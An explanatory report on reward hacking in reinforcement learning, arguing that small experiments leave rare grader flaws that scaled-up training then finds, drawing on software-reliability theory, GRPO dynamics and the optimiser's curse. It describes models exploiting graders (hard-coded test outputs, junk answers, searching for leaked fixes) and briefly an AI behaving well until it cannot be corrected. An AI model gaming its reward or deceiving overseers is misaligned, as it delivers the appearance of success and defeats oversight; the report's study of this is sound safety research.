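# Why reward hacks tend to appear when training is scaled up, and how early experiments miss the flaws behind them

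## What is a reward hack, and what grows when training is scaled up?

Reward hacking occurs when an AI system earns a high score in training without doing what its designers wanted. It is a problem in reinforcement learning (RL), a training method in which a system tries actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that score well. Developers use RL to train game-playing programs, robots and the large language models behind chatbots and coding assistants. In each case, they have to build a way of scoring the system's actions, and the score only approximates what they want.

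*Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) describes the usual setup for training a coding model. Developers take a public software project as it stood just before somebody fixed a known bug. They give the model the project's files and a description of the bug, but hold back a set of unit tests, which are short programs that run the code and check its output. These tests fail on the old code and pass once the real fix is in. The model works in a loop. It writes a response, which may contain a command to open a file or run a program. The surrounding software executes the command and adds the result to the text the model reads next. The loop ends when the model sends a response with no command. The hidden tests then run, and the attempt earns the reward if they pass.

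Training repeats this over many bugs, usually with several attempts at each, and keeps adjusting the numbers inside the network to make higher-scoring attempts more probable. Researchers call the system being trained the policy, because it works as a rule for choosing each possible action with some probability in a given situation. The grader is whatever computes the score, here the unit tests, and the score is the proxy reward. The designers want a correct fix that the project's owners would be glad to have. A measure of that would be the true reward, but computing it takes too much work for it to be used in training.

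The gap between passing the tests and being right can be large. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers (the people who decide which changes enter a software project) to review 296 patches by AI models from mid-2024 to late 2025. Roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been accepted into the project. That figure is adjusted for the maintainers' strictness, since they also rejected about a third of the human-written patches that had been accepted. Some of their complaints were about style, but others were that the patch broke other code or failed to fix the bug. The models are old by now, and they had no chance to revise their work, as a human contributor would. A clumsy patch that passes the tests is also not a reward hack, but the result gives an idea of the size of the gap.

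Unit tests are one of several kinds of grader, and *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) finds a gap in each of the main kinds. A reward model, which is a second network trained on people's choices between pairs of answers, reduces many considerations to one number, and an authoritative tone or tidy formatting can raise that number. A language model used as a judge has its own blind spots, which affect the score. Even automatic checkers, which seem more reliable, check only the outcome and ignore how the policy reached it, whether they run unit tests or compare an answer with the known answer to a mathematics problem.

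### Flaws and hacks

Suppose the task is to write a function that sorts lists, and the tests run it only on the five example lists in the task description. A program that stores the five sorted lists and returns the matching one would pass. A flaw is a place where the proxy reward gives a high score to something the designers do not want. The flaw here is in the tests, and it existed before any model attempted the task. A reward hack is behaviour by the policy that uses a flaw to score highly.

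The usual definitions of reward hacking combine a loophole with its exploitation. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), for instance, defines it as getting more reward than intended by exploiting loopholes in the process that determines the reward. The two are worth separating because a loophole can exist for years without anyone exploiting it.

The early-1980s arcade game Q\*bert is a good example. A team at the University of Freiburg used it to test evolution strategies, an old search method that makes random changes to a policy and favours those that raise the score. *Back to Basics* (2018) reports that the search found a way to complete the first level after which the game does not advance. Instead, the platforms blink, the player wanders about, and the score climbs to nearly a million within the time limit. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection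 of such anecdotes, lists the bug as previously unknown, though it had presumably been in the code since the game was written.

*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) shows the same thing in a controlled experiment with language models. The team trained a small language model on mathematics problems, with another language model as the only grader. The grader accepted a lone opening brace as the correct answer on 63% of problems, and the words "Thought process:" on 61%. The training run had 300 steps, with 32 problems per step and eight attempts at each problem, which makes 76,800 attempts. The policy produced one of the 14 kinds of junk answer that the team was watching for in only five of those attempts, and no hacking followed. The flaws were still exploitable, since all three runs on hard problems against this grader ended in hacking when the team first fine-tuned the policy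 to produce junk answers occasionally. RL can strengthen a behaviour only if the policy produces it and gets a reward for it.

Even flaws that researchers plant can go largely unused. For *Investigating reward hacking*, researchers at EleutherAI wrote a library of coding problems with 26 kinds of deliberately exploitable grader. Qwen models learned to hack these graders very slowly unless the researchers asked them to look for hacks.

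The behaviour can also continue after the flaw is fixed. A carelessly made copy of a software project can give the model access to later versions of the project, including the official bug fix. Gui removed every such leak, but nearly all the released models in the study still searched for the fix. There was nothing to find and the search earned no reward, so it was at most an attempted hack. Gui attributes the searching to a habit the models picked up in training environments that did leak. That is plausible, but the study observed only finished models, not their training.

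### What a scale jump enlarges

A scale jump is a large increase, often tenfold or more, in one or more of the things that go into a training run. Developers make these jumps because they usually get a more useful model out of them. For the coding model, the following can grow:

- Model size, meaning the number of adjustable values (parameters) in the network. A bigger network can represent more complicated rules for choosing actions.
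- Training steps. Each step shifts the policy slightly, so a long run can end much further from its starting point than a short one.
- Samples per problem, the attempts that the policy makes at each bug. A rare kind of attempt has more chances to turn up and receive a score.
- The length of the reasoning that the model writes before it acts, and the length of the episode, which is the number of times it may go round the loop. The models in Gui's study typically began with an honest attempt and went looking for the official fix only once that had stalled. A tight limit on turns would have ended some of those episodes too early for the search to start.
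- Tools and available actions. A policy that can only submit the text of a function has no means of reading the project's history or deleting a test file. With a command line it may be able to do both.

The number of steps and the number of samples per problem multiply, so increasing each tenfold would turn the 76,800 attempts in Lyu and colleagues' run into 7.68 million, with the same model and grader. Unlike extra attempts, new tools can let the model reach a flaw that it could not have reached before in any number of attempts.

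Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, group such quantities under the term optimisation power, which they define as the effective search space of policies that the system has access to. They say it is implicitly determined by model size, training steps, the action space and the observation space (what the system can perceive). Samples per problem and length of reasoning are not on their list but fit the definition. The word "effective" matters because a network may be able to represent a policy that its training would never reach. Optimisation power has no unit. In their experiments, Pan and colleagues vary one factor at a time as a proxy for it, and they warn that a larger model is not always more capable.

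### Whether a proxy can be free of flaws

None of this growth would matter if designers could write a proxy reward with no flaws in it. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when that is possible. Write T(π) for the true reward that a policy π earns on average, and P(π) for its average proxy reward. The two rewards are hackable, on a given set of policies, if the set contains some π₁ and π₂ with

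T(π₁) > T(π₂) and P(π₁) < P(π₂).

A proxy reward and a true reward are hackable if some change of policy raises the proxy reward and lowers the true one, and unhackable otherwise.

Their example is a cleaning robot in a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Each clean room is worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy counts only the attic, the rewards are hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores 1 on the proxy and is worth 1, while cleaning the other two rooms scores 0 and is worth 2. If the proxy counts the attic and the bedroom, the rewards are unhackable, because the two rewards don't rank any pair of the eight possible combinations of clean rooms in opposite orders.

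That result depends on the robot making yes-or-no choices, and it fails if the robot can act at random some of the time. Suppose one robot always cleans just the kitchen, while another cleans just the attic on a random half of days and does nothing on the rest. The kitchen robot earns a true reward of 1 and a proxy reward of 0. The attic robot earns 0.5 on both. The proxy ranks the worse robot higher, so the pair of rewards that looked safe is hackable.

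Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in general. Their theorem applies to any set of policies that contains an open set, which roughly means that the set includes some policy whose action probabilities can change slightly in any direction without leaving the set. On such a set, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all the policies identically or if one of them gives every policy the same value. A proxy that ranks the policies identically is effectively the true reward, and one that gives them all the same value is useless for training.

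The reason is geometric. A policy's average reward is a sum over situations and actions of the reward for taking that action there, multiplied by how often the policy does so (with later steps counting for less). If we treat those frequencies as coordinates, each reward function defines a direction in which value rises. If the true and proxy directions differ and the policy can move in any direction, some change to the policy raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward. The same holds among policies that score close to the maximum on the proxy, because that set also contains an open set, a region where a policy can move slightly in any direction.

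The exception is a finite list of policies, for which Skalse and colleagues show that a useful unhackable proxy different from the true reward always exists. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this slightly by requiring that the policies' frequencies not all lie on a single line. But a language model picks each word by probability, and training shifts those probabilities by small amounts, so a short fixed list describes it poorly. The main theorem does not apply exactly either, because a network of fixed size cannot represent every combination of probabilities. Still, it is hard to see why that limitation would happen to exclude all the bad combinations.

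A more serious complaint, from *Correlated Proxies* (2024), is that the standard is too strict because only a rescaled copy of the true reward could pass. Skalse and colleagues largely concede the point, and they state outright that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking. A single misranked pair makes two rewards hackable, however small the loss and however unlikely training is to come across it. Some misranked pairs are harmless. For example, a dishwashing robot that solved climate change but left the plates dirty would do badly on the proxy and very well on the true reward, so it would be no cause for concern if training produced it.

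The theorem still implies that almost any proxy worth training on will have flaws somewhere. It doesn't show how bad they are or whether a particular training run will reach them, so we still need to know which flaws training exploits, and when.

### The two-part claim

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an early and influential research agenda, compared reward hacks to software bugs. It argued that a more complex agent with more available strategies is more likely to have a workable hack, just as a longer program is more likely to have a bug. It noted that such problems might not occur in the relatively simple systems of the time, or that developers could correct them during ordinary development, but it expected more trouble with more complicated rewards and agents that act over longer periods. A later forum post, *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier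 LLMs*, applies the same idea to language models. It argues that many recent hacks would have been too difficult for any model before 2024, so the rate of difficult hacks should jump once models can carry them out. The post leaves open what effect further gains in ability would have.

Together, these observations suggest a claim with two parts. First, developers run small experiments, notice the hacks that appear and repair the reward, so the remaining flaws are mostly ones that a small optimiser has trouble finding. Second, a larger optimiser searches a wider range of policies and finds some of those flaws. Either part could be false on its own. A good repair prompted by an easy-to-find flaw might also fix harder ones, and the large run might not find the flaws that remain.

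## Why do small experiments leave behind the flaws that a larger run finds?

A small training run tests the grader as well as the policy. Each attempt has some chance, ε, of exploiting a given flaw and earning the reward. This chance, called the flaw's exposure, is the share of attempts in which the policy produces the corresponding bad answer, multiplied by the share of those answers that the grader accepts.

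If ε stays fixed and the attempts are independent, one attempt misses the flaw with probability 1 − ε, and t attempts all miss it with probability (1 − ε)^t. For small ε this is almost exactly

e^(−εt).

On average, the flaw should turn up εt times. If ε is one in a thousand, the flaw should turn up ten times in 10,000 attempts, and the chance of missing it entirely is about one in 22,000. If ε is one in a million, the same run misses the flaw 99% of the time.

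Suppose the developers notice every hack that turns up in a small experiment and repair the grader each time. They will remove nearly all the common flaws but hardly any of the rare ones. The remaining flaws will therefore be mostly the ones that are hard to find, even though the team fixed everything it saw.

### Five flaws and two runs

Suppose a grader has five flaws, the most common appearing in one in a hundred attempts and the rarest in one in a million. A team runs 10,000 attempts, fixes the flaws it finds, and then runs a million attempts with the repaired grader.

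| Rate of the flaw (ε) | Chance that the small run finds it | Chance that only the large run finds it | Chance that neither finds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 10⁻³ | over 99.9% | under 0.1% | 0% |
| 10⁻⁴ | 63% | 37% | 0% |
| 10⁻⁵ | 10% | 90% | under 0.1% |
| 10⁻⁶ | 1% | 63% | 36% |
| Average number of flaws | 2.7 | 1.9 | 0.4 |

The small run finds about 2.7 flaws on average, and the large run finds about 1.9 more.

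The repairs cut the share of attempts that use a flaw from about one in 90 to about one in 21,000, a more than 200-fold improvement that looks like a great success to the team. But at the new rate, a million attempts would still contain about 47 hacks, even if training did nothing to make them more common. Training tends to make them more common, and a few lucky attempts can be enough for a hack to start spreading, although the five junk answers in Lyu and colleagues' run led to nothing.

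### What testing leaves behind in software

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* likened reward hacks to software bugs, and software engineers have long studied how testing affects the bugs in large programs. In *Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species*, Brady, Anderson and Ball (1999) began with a puzzle about why a large program's failure rate falls far more slowly than exponentially as engineers test and fix it, even though a single bug survives t random tests with probability e^(−εt). A review of the bug history of IBM's mainframe operating systems had found that the chance of the t-th test failing was roughly k/t, for some constant k. If a program follows this pattern, it needs at least 10,000 hours of testing to run for 10,000 hours between failures.

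The explanation is that a large program contains bugs with very different rates. Write ρ(ε) for the density of bugs at each rate, so that ρ(ε)dε is the number with rates between ε and ε + dε. Every bug that is still present adds its own rate to the total. If engineers fix each bug as soon as it shows itself, the failure rate after t tests is

E(t) = ∫ ε ρ(ε) e^(−εt) dε.

When ρ(ε) = k/ε, the two factors of ε cancel and the integral comes to k/t. This density puts the same number of bugs in every tenfold band of rates, so there are as many between one in a million and one in 100,000 as between one in a thousand and one in a hundred. Testing tends to remove the bugs with the highest rates first. Once one band is cleared, the next band down becomes the main source of failures, and clearing it takes ten times as many tests.

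Brady and colleagues use methods from thermodynamics to argue that k/t should hold approximately in any large system, as long as the tests outnumber the original bugs and are far fewer than the possible inputs. The argument doesn't determine the size of k, which could be negligible in a particular program. Their evidence that k usually isn't negligible is that large systems have proved very hard to debug, and that the measured bugs of many commercial products follow k/ε at lower rates and a steeper curve at higher ones.

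They also prove what they call a version of Murphy's law: debugging removes only the minimum number of bugs needed to pass the tests. Any bug that the tests do not touch remains. They report a related pattern from their own experience of software development. After a debugging team has quickly improved a program and reached the point of diminishing returns, a new tester often finds several important bugs almost at once.

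Bishop and Bloomfield (1996) had already published a similar result in *A conservative theory for long-term reliability-growth prediction*, and the report's preface credits them. Their version does not assume a particular spread of rates. After t tests, a bug with rate ε contributes ε·e^(−εt) to the failure rate on average. This is small for common bugs, which have probably been removed by then, and for very rare bugs, which seldom cause a failure. The contribution is largest when ε = 1/t, where it equals 1/(et), with e about 2.718. A program that started with N bugs therefore has an expected failure rate of at most N/(et).

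In the example with five flaws, this bound is about 1.8 in 10,000 after the small run, roughly four times the actual figure. The flaw with a rate of one in 10,000 accounts for almost 80% of that actual figure. So the hack most likely to turn up early in the large run is one that the small run had a fair chance of finding but missed.

### Equal multiplications, equal numbers of new flaws

If the failure rate after u attempts is k/u, then k/u is also the chance that the next attempt finds something new. Adding up those chances from t attempts to st attempts gives

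∫ (k/u) du = k·ln(st) − k·ln(t) = k·ln(s).

The number of new flaws depends on the multiplication s but not on the starting point t. Going from 1,000 attempts to 10,000 reveals about 2.3 × k new flaws, and so does going from a million to ten million. The example has one flaw in each tenfold band, so k is about 0.43 and a hundredfold increase should reveal two flaws. The calculation gave 1.9 because the list stops at one in a million.

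Fortunately, the number of new flaws grows much more slowly than the run. With the same k, a millionfold increase would reveal only six. But as long as the pattern holds, developers should expect each tenfold increase to reveal about as many new flaws as the one before, even after a few rounds of repair.

Software testing provides some direct evidence for this pattern. A fuzzer is a program that feeds generated inputs to another program and watches for crashes. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, collected more than four years of processor time from fuzzing almost 300 programs. They found that discovering a given number of extra bugs required multiplying the number of machines. For example, if 100 times as many machines find five new critical bugs, then once those are fixed, another hundredfold increase should find at most five more. Twice as many machines, however, found the same bugs again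 in half the time.

A straight line against the logarithm of the number of machines explained more than 97% of the variation in most of their tests, but it fitted less well on several of the six programs they tested with a different fuzzer. They estimated the results for larger fleets of machines by rescaling the times in their recordings, rather than by running those fleets, and assumed that twice the machines generate twice the inputs with no overhead. The fuzzers resemble RL more closely than random testing does, because they keep the inputs that reached new code and build further inputs from them.

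### Applying the result to rewards

None of this work is about rewards. To apply it to reward flaws is an inference, which rests on the following assumptions:

- The reward has many flaws, and their rates range over several orders of magnitude.
- Each flaw has a fixed rate, and repairing one flaw does not affect the others.
- The developers notice every flaw that turns up, and their repairs work.

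The assumption of many flaws seems reasonable when training a large coding model, because the grader consists of thousands of sets of tests, each with its own gaps. It is less reasonable for a short rule in a simple game, where a larger run finds nothing new once the few flaws have been found. Brady and colleagues expect a small system with only a few defects to improve exponentially as its most common remaining defect disappears.

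The range of rates matters just as much. Suppose a reward has 20 flaws that all have a rate of one in a thousand. A run of 10,000 attempts will almost certainly find all of them, leaving none for the large run to find. If all 20 have a rate of one in a million, the small run will probably find none, while a million attempts will find about 13. Bishop and Bloomfield call such a cluster a spike, and their bound is tightest in this case. New flaws appear steadily, following k·ln(s), only when the rates are well spread out.

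A repair can also remove more flaws than the formula assumes. In the earlier example, a program passes its tests by storing five sorted lists. If the developers add a sixth list to the tests, they block that program but not one that stores six. If they instead generate new random lists after the policy has submitted its code, they remove every hack of this kind, including those that no policy has tried yet, because the repair removes the cause the flaws share. This is the best reason to doubt that small experiments must leave the rare flaws in place, and it makes the quality of the repairs as important as their number.

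Repairing one hack can also make another more common than it would have been, because a policy that was earning reward from the first may shift to a similar one that still works. Even without repairs, the rates of hacks are unlikely to stay fixed, because training changes how often the policy does things. A hack that depends on some skill becomes more likely as the policy acquires that skill. But a policy that learns to solve the problems honestly may produce fewer of the junk answers that happen to fool the grader.

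Bishop and Bloomfield describe how a program's failure rate jumps each time it enters a new mode of operation, because the bugs in that mode have had no testing. The rate then begins to fall again, which produces a saw-tooth pattern over time. They suspect something similar happened with a family of telephone exchanges that became less reliable, after long use, when the company installed them at new sites. Giving a model a command line is also a change of mode, since no earlier attempt has tested the flaws that require one. A larger policy may likewise be more like Brady and colleagues' new tester than like the old tester working longer hours.

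The remaining assumption is that developers notice the flaws that turn up. If a bug has to cause d failures before engineers can trace it, Bishop and Bloomfield's bound becomes d times larger. If the team in the example reads a random 1% of its 10,000 attempts, it has in effect made only 100, and on average it will notice about 0.7 of the five flaws instead of 2.7. RL partly makes up for this, because a hack that training reinforces soon fills the transcripts and becomes hard to miss, although it also raises the score as it spreads.

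### Discarding whole reward designs

Besides patching a reward, teams discard reward designs that fail early and keep the ones that seem to work. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) drew on correspondence with researchers who had trained self-driving systems by RL. Those behind eight publications described how they had arrived at their rewards, and all had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the system learned a satisfying policy. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 RL experts and found that 92% had used trial and error for their most recent reward.

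Choosing designs by their results in small runs filters flaws in the same way as patching. If the model exploits a flaw in a small run, the team drops the design. If it doesn't, the design looks sound and goes on to the larger run with the flaw still in it.

Booth and colleagues also watched as 30 people with RL training designed a reward for a toy problem. An agent moves around a small grid and should spend as much time as possible fed. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, so it has to go back and forth between food in one corner and water in another. Participants had an hour to choose a learning algorithm, its settings, and a reward for each combination of hungry or fed and thirsty or not thirsty.

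The policy that earned the most reward was the right one for 25 of the 30 rewards when the food and water were in neighbouring corners, but for only 14 when they were in opposite corners. One participant's reward gave 0.5 per step to an agent that was hungry but not thirsty. When the food was near, the agent could still earn more by going to eat, but when it was far away, the best policy was to stay by the water and collect 0.5 per step for the rest of the episode.

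The software placed the food and water at random for each new agent. They were in opposite corners in four of the 12 possible layouts, so by the same survival calculation, someone who trained three agents, the minimum, had a 30% chance of never seeing such a layout. The participants were short of time, and a harder layout, rather than a stronger optimiser, exposed the flaws. Still, they were knowledgeable and had only four numbers to choose, and about half submitted a reward that failed on some layouts.

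A reward that does well in a small experiment may also owe its success to that experiment's settings. Booth and colleagues ranked 5,196 rewards by how well agents did the real task after training on them, then repeated the ranking with different settings of the learning algorithm. The correlations between the rankings were only 0.04 to 0.12. This problem is different from reward hacking, but it also makes good results in a small run weaker evidence that the reward is good.

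Language models now do much of this trial and error. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), by researchers from the Anthropic Fellows Program, the University of Edinburgh and Anthropic, compares methods in which a language model writes the reward as a short program. In one example, a robot arm has to press a button. The language model writes eight rewards, and the system trains a policy on each for a million steps. The policies' success rates range from 0% to 89%. The system keeps the reward that produced the best policy and prompts the language model to improve it. This is much faster than human trial and error, and it can discard many designs without anyone checking why they failed.

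### Hacks that pass for progress

Selecting for the highest score will not remove a hack that raises that score. A small experiment can therefore miss a flaw either because the policy never reached it, as in the survival calculation, or because the policy exploited it and the team mistook the higher score for progress.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* contains clear cases of misread progress. Two of the researchers watched videos of trained policies and rated how natural the behaviour looked. On a benchmark with a simulated humanoid robot, nine of 67 trained policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark's reference reward for walking or crawling. The raters judged all nine unnatural, and some of the robots flailed wildly. To check that the fault lay in the benchmark and not in some oddity of RL, the researchers hand-wrote policies that hopped backwards or rocked in place.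 These scored about as well.

In another task, a robot arm had to scratch a patient's itch. One policy scored well on the reference reward but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. A person watching the video could easily have missed this, because force is hard to see. The study had only two raters, and "natural" is a matter of judgment, though they had little trouble agreeing about the humanoid. An automated method that used only the benchmark score would have counted all of these policies as successes.

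Extra attempts help a team find a flaw that the policy hasn't reached. They don't help if the hack is already happening and the team has misread it. The team then needs to check the true reward more closely, for instance by reading transcripts or measuring the force on the patient's arm. In a larger run, an unreached flaw leads to new behaviour, while a misread hack becomes more frequent or more extreme.

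When a large run turns up a hack, the records of the earlier small runs are therefore worth searching. If the hack appears in them, the small runs had already exposed the flaw and the team overlooked it. The surprise then had little to do with the flaw's rarity, which the selection argument depends on.

### The safety-test objection

The idea that good behaviour in a weak system may not last predates the current experiments on language models. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, set it out in *Context disaster*, a page on Arbital, a website that explained topics in mathematics and AI alignment. The page answers the philosopher John Danaher's "safety test objection" to predictions of AI catastrophe. Danaher's objection is that people can test an AI in a constrained environment before releasing it, and that rigorous testing should ensure that it is safe. Yudkowsky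 adds a version of the objection based on ability, in which careful engineers watch each AI while it is weak and reject any that misbehave, so only the well-behaved ones ever become strong.

In reply, Yudkowsky compares testing to drawing balls from a barrel. Random draws from barrel A support statistical guarantees about further draws from A, but not about draws from barrel B, and he treats a weak AI and a strong one as different barrels. He concedes that draws from A can still provide some information about B if the barrels are similar, but argues that there are specific reasons to expect a difference in this case.

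One reason is that a stronger system chooses from a wider set of policies. Let Π₁ be the set that the weak system can find and Π₂ the wider set open to it later. Let π₁ and π₂ be the policies with the highest proxy reward in each set, and count not running the system at all as a true reward of zero. Slightly simplified and in the notation used earlier, the danger is that

T(π₁) > 0 but T(π₂) < 0.

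A larger run has the same goal as a small experiment but can choose from more policies. Choosing the highest-scoring policy from a larger set also favours policies that the proxy overrates, an effect known as the optimiser's curse.

The page illustrates this with a deliberately simple story. Programmers train an AI to make people smile. At first it has few options and can produce smiles only by doing its work well. Then it gains control of some robots and discovers tickling, so the programmers change its goal to exclude smiles that come from tickling. Later it works out that heroin would produce a great deal of what it counts as happiness. The ban on tickling had blocked only one expression of the underlying tendency. The page also considers programmers who see an early sign of trouble and merely think it "cute". In that case the flaw has already appeared, but the developers have misread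 it.

Yudkowsky is more pessimistic about patches than Bishop and Bloomfield, who assume that fixing one bug leaves the others as they were. He expects the pressure that produced the patched flaw to produce a similar one, and argues that a system that needed patching is very likely to have further failures that a smarter version will find. The software model supports a milder form of this inference. If recent tenfold increases in scale have each revealed three flaws, three is a sensible guess for the next one. But programmers can patch the underlying tendency itself, as with the random lists for the sorting program, though the fable supposes that they don't.

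The page also discusses an AI that understands what its developers want to see and behaves well until they can no longer correct it. Danaher had complained that if we take this possibility seriously, no amount of evidence could rule it out. Yudkowsky largely agrees when the evidence is outward behaviour over a short period. A con artist hoping to steal ten billion dollars and an honest donor would both hand over five-dollar bills beforehand, so the bills are almost no help in telling them apart.

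The selection argument doesn't depend on anything like this. A policy that has never come across a flaw isn't concealing anything, and its behaviour in a small run is reliable evidence of how often it uses the flaws it can reach. So the argument refutes only the strong form of Danaher's objection, that rigorous testing ensures safety. Small tests still have some value, part of which can be calculated.

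### How much a small run can still tell us

Suppose a team makes t attempts, checks all of them properly and finds no hacks. If the combined rate of all the flaws were 3/t, the probability of a clean run would be e⁻³, or about 5%, so the team can be 95% confident that the combined rate is below 3/t. After 10,000 clean attempts, the team can be fairly sure that fewer than three attempts in 10,000 would use a flaw. That still allows up to 300 hacks in a million attempts, even before RL reinforces any of them.

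If some hacks did turn up, their frequencies contain more information. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) borrows a method that ecologists use to estimate how many species they have missed in a rainforest. Under this method, called the Good–Turing estimate, the chance that the next test reveals something new is roughly the number of things that have turned up exactly once, divided by the number of tests. In one case, a fuzzer ran 63.6 million inputs in 12 hours on a program that reads image files. Exactly one input had followed each of 447 execution paths, so the chance of a new path was about seven in a million. After 24 hours it was less than one in a million. The program had not crashed in that time, but the estimate still put an upper limit on the chance that the next input would crash it.

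A training team could do the same with kinds of hack. It would have to stop training the policy before sampling from it, because RL repeats whatever earns a reward and a rare hack would soon become common. The method also needs many flaws to work well. In the example with five, more than half of small runs would contain no hack that appeared exactly once. The estimate would then be zero, although on average about 2.6 of the five flaws would remain unfound after such a run. Measuring the exposure of particular flaws directly avoids some of these difficulties, but only for flaws that somebody has thought of.

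The greater problem is how far such estimates can be extrapolated. Ecologists normally advise going no further than twice the sample size, but training is often scaled up tenfold or more. Böhme tested extrapolations of how much of the image program's code the fuzzer would cover. One was accurate to about a percentage point over a tenfold increase, but another was badly wrong well within the twofold limit. It predicted that coverage would rise from 70.5% at ten minutes to 71.7% at 15, when it actually rose to 83.3%. Böhme attributes the sudden rise to the way the fuzzer adapts its inputs to what it has already found. Training also adapts to what it has found, and does so far more thoroughly than the fuzzer.

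These estimates also cover only the situations that the tester can reach. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) gives the example of Alice, who designs a reward for a robot that should find a pot of gold and keep to dirt paths where possible. She is picturing places without lava, so she leaves it out of the reward, and when the robot later encounters lava, it drives straight in. More testing in the original settings would not have revealed the flaw, because it can't appear where there is no lava. The paper concludes that a robot should treat a designed reward as evidence of what the designer wanted in the settings she considered, and remain uncertain about what she wanted in others.

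## How does a stronger optimiser reach flaws that a weaker one misses?

In this report so far, a large run has differed from a small one mainly in its number of attempts. But a stronger optimiser also selects harder for high scores and can carry out hacks that a weaker policy would bungle. It also gets better at the intended task, which works against hacking.

### More attempts, and what follows a lucky one

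By the earlier calculation, a hack that a policy produces once in 10,000 outputs turns up in about 1% of runs of 100 outputs, 63% of runs of 10,000 and nearly all runs of 100,000. The hack would hardly matter if it stayed that rare, but training can make it more common.

Many language-model training runs use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) describes. The policy makes several attempts at the same problem. Each attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation, and training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely.

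In a group of eight attempts, with a reward of 1 for passing and 0 for failing, a hack that is the only attempt to pass has an advantage of about 2.6. If four honest attempts also pass, its advantage falls to about 0.8, and if all seven others pass honestly, it is zero. The same hack is therefore strongly reinforced on a hard problem but not on one the policy already solves.

In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) work out how the mix of answers changes over time in RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which means training against automatic checks. They divide answers into correct ones, hacks that the grader accepts, and answers that it rejects, and they assume that the grader accepts every correct answer. If c and h are the shares of correct answers and hacks, the accepted share is a = c + h, and the hacked share, the fraction of accepted answers that are hacks, is q =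 h/a.

Training pushes a upwards, and q does not enter the objective at all, so both can rise together. The share of correct answers falls whenever

a · dq/dt > (1 − q) · da/dt.

The left side is the correctness lost as accepted answers shift towards hacks, and the right side is the correctness gained as the grader accepts more answers.

Whether q rises depends on how the network's parameters tie the three kinds of answer together. Let s_c, s_h and s_r be the directions in which a change to the parameters most quickly raises the log-probability of correct, hacked and rejected answers. Then

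d/dt ln(h/c) = a(1 − a) · [(s_h − s_c)·(s_c − s_r) + q·|s_h − s_c|²].

The last term is never negative and, for given directions, it grows with q, so a common hack tends to become more common. The other term is negative if learning the task moves the policy away from the hack, and positive if the changes that favour correct answers over rejected ones favour hacks even more.

In the simplest case, the policy chooses among three answers, one of each kind, and each has its own parameter. The formula becomes

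d/dt ln(h/c) = (1 − a)(h − c),

so the hacked share grows only if hacks are more common than correct answers. A hack with a rate of one in 10,000 would lose ground on a problem that the policy solves 30% of the time, but gain ground on one that it solves once in a million attempts.

Real networks share parameters between answers, which can help a hack spread from a smaller initial share of answers. Moya and colleagues simulated a simple one-step task in which hacks initially made up 10%, 30% or 50% of accepted answers. Correctness improved when hacks started at 10%, improved and then declined at 30%, and declined throughout at 50%.

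They also trained a small language model to replace the digits in a sequence, using a grader that checked only the last two. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the grader accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to test problems, but only 2.2% were correct. This experiment is about how a hack spreads rather than how a policy finds one, because each prompt contained a wrong answer with the right last two digits, and the team had already trained the model on examples of copying it.

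### Harder selection

Best-of-n sampling is easier to analyse than RL, which shifts the probabilities of many answers at once. In best-of-n, a model writes n answers and the system returns the one with the highest proxy reward, so a larger n means stronger selection. Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that, because every answer still comes from the original model, whether this method finds a rare exploit depends on the exploit's original probability and on n.

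The option with the highest score is usually worth less than its score, even if the scores are right on average. This effect is called the optimiser's curse. Smith and Winkler (2007), in a correction to their paper on it, give figures for a choice among three options whose estimated values have random errors with a standard deviation of 1. If all three options are really worth zero, the highest estimate averages 0.85, so it is too high by 0.85 on average. This average overestimate is smaller when one option really is better. It falls to 0.54 if the true values are spaced 1 apart, and to 0.07 if they are spaced 3 apart, when the best option is chosen 98% of the time.

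The effect grows with the number of options. Suppose the true values of a model's answers follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the proxy reward is the true value plus an independent error with the same distribution. The largest of n draws from such a distribution averages a little less than √(2 ln n), a standard result that *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) uses to analyse best-of-n. On average, half of the winner's score is true value and half is error. Using exact averages for the largest draw:

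| Answers sampled (n) | Winner's proxy reward | Winner's true value | Winner's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 2.7 |

In this case, as selection gets harder, the proxy overestimates the winner's quality by more and more, but the winner keeps getting better.

Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse* credits this observation to the researcher Scott Garrabrant. The title is Yudkowsky's name for the optimiser's curse combined with Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. The page argues that selecting hard on a proxy favours policies that the proxy rates higher than people's values would, and that this gets worse as the set of possible policies widens.

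The page also has an example in which selection does real harm because some estimates are much noisier than others. Five actions are worth $10 each, and their estimates have a standard deviation of $2. Another five would each lose $20, and their estimates have a standard deviation of $100. Choosing the action with the highest estimate picks a bad one about 38% of the time when there is one action of each kind, and about 90% of the time when there are five of each. The chance rises because, with more bad actions, at least one is more likely to get an estimate that is far too high.

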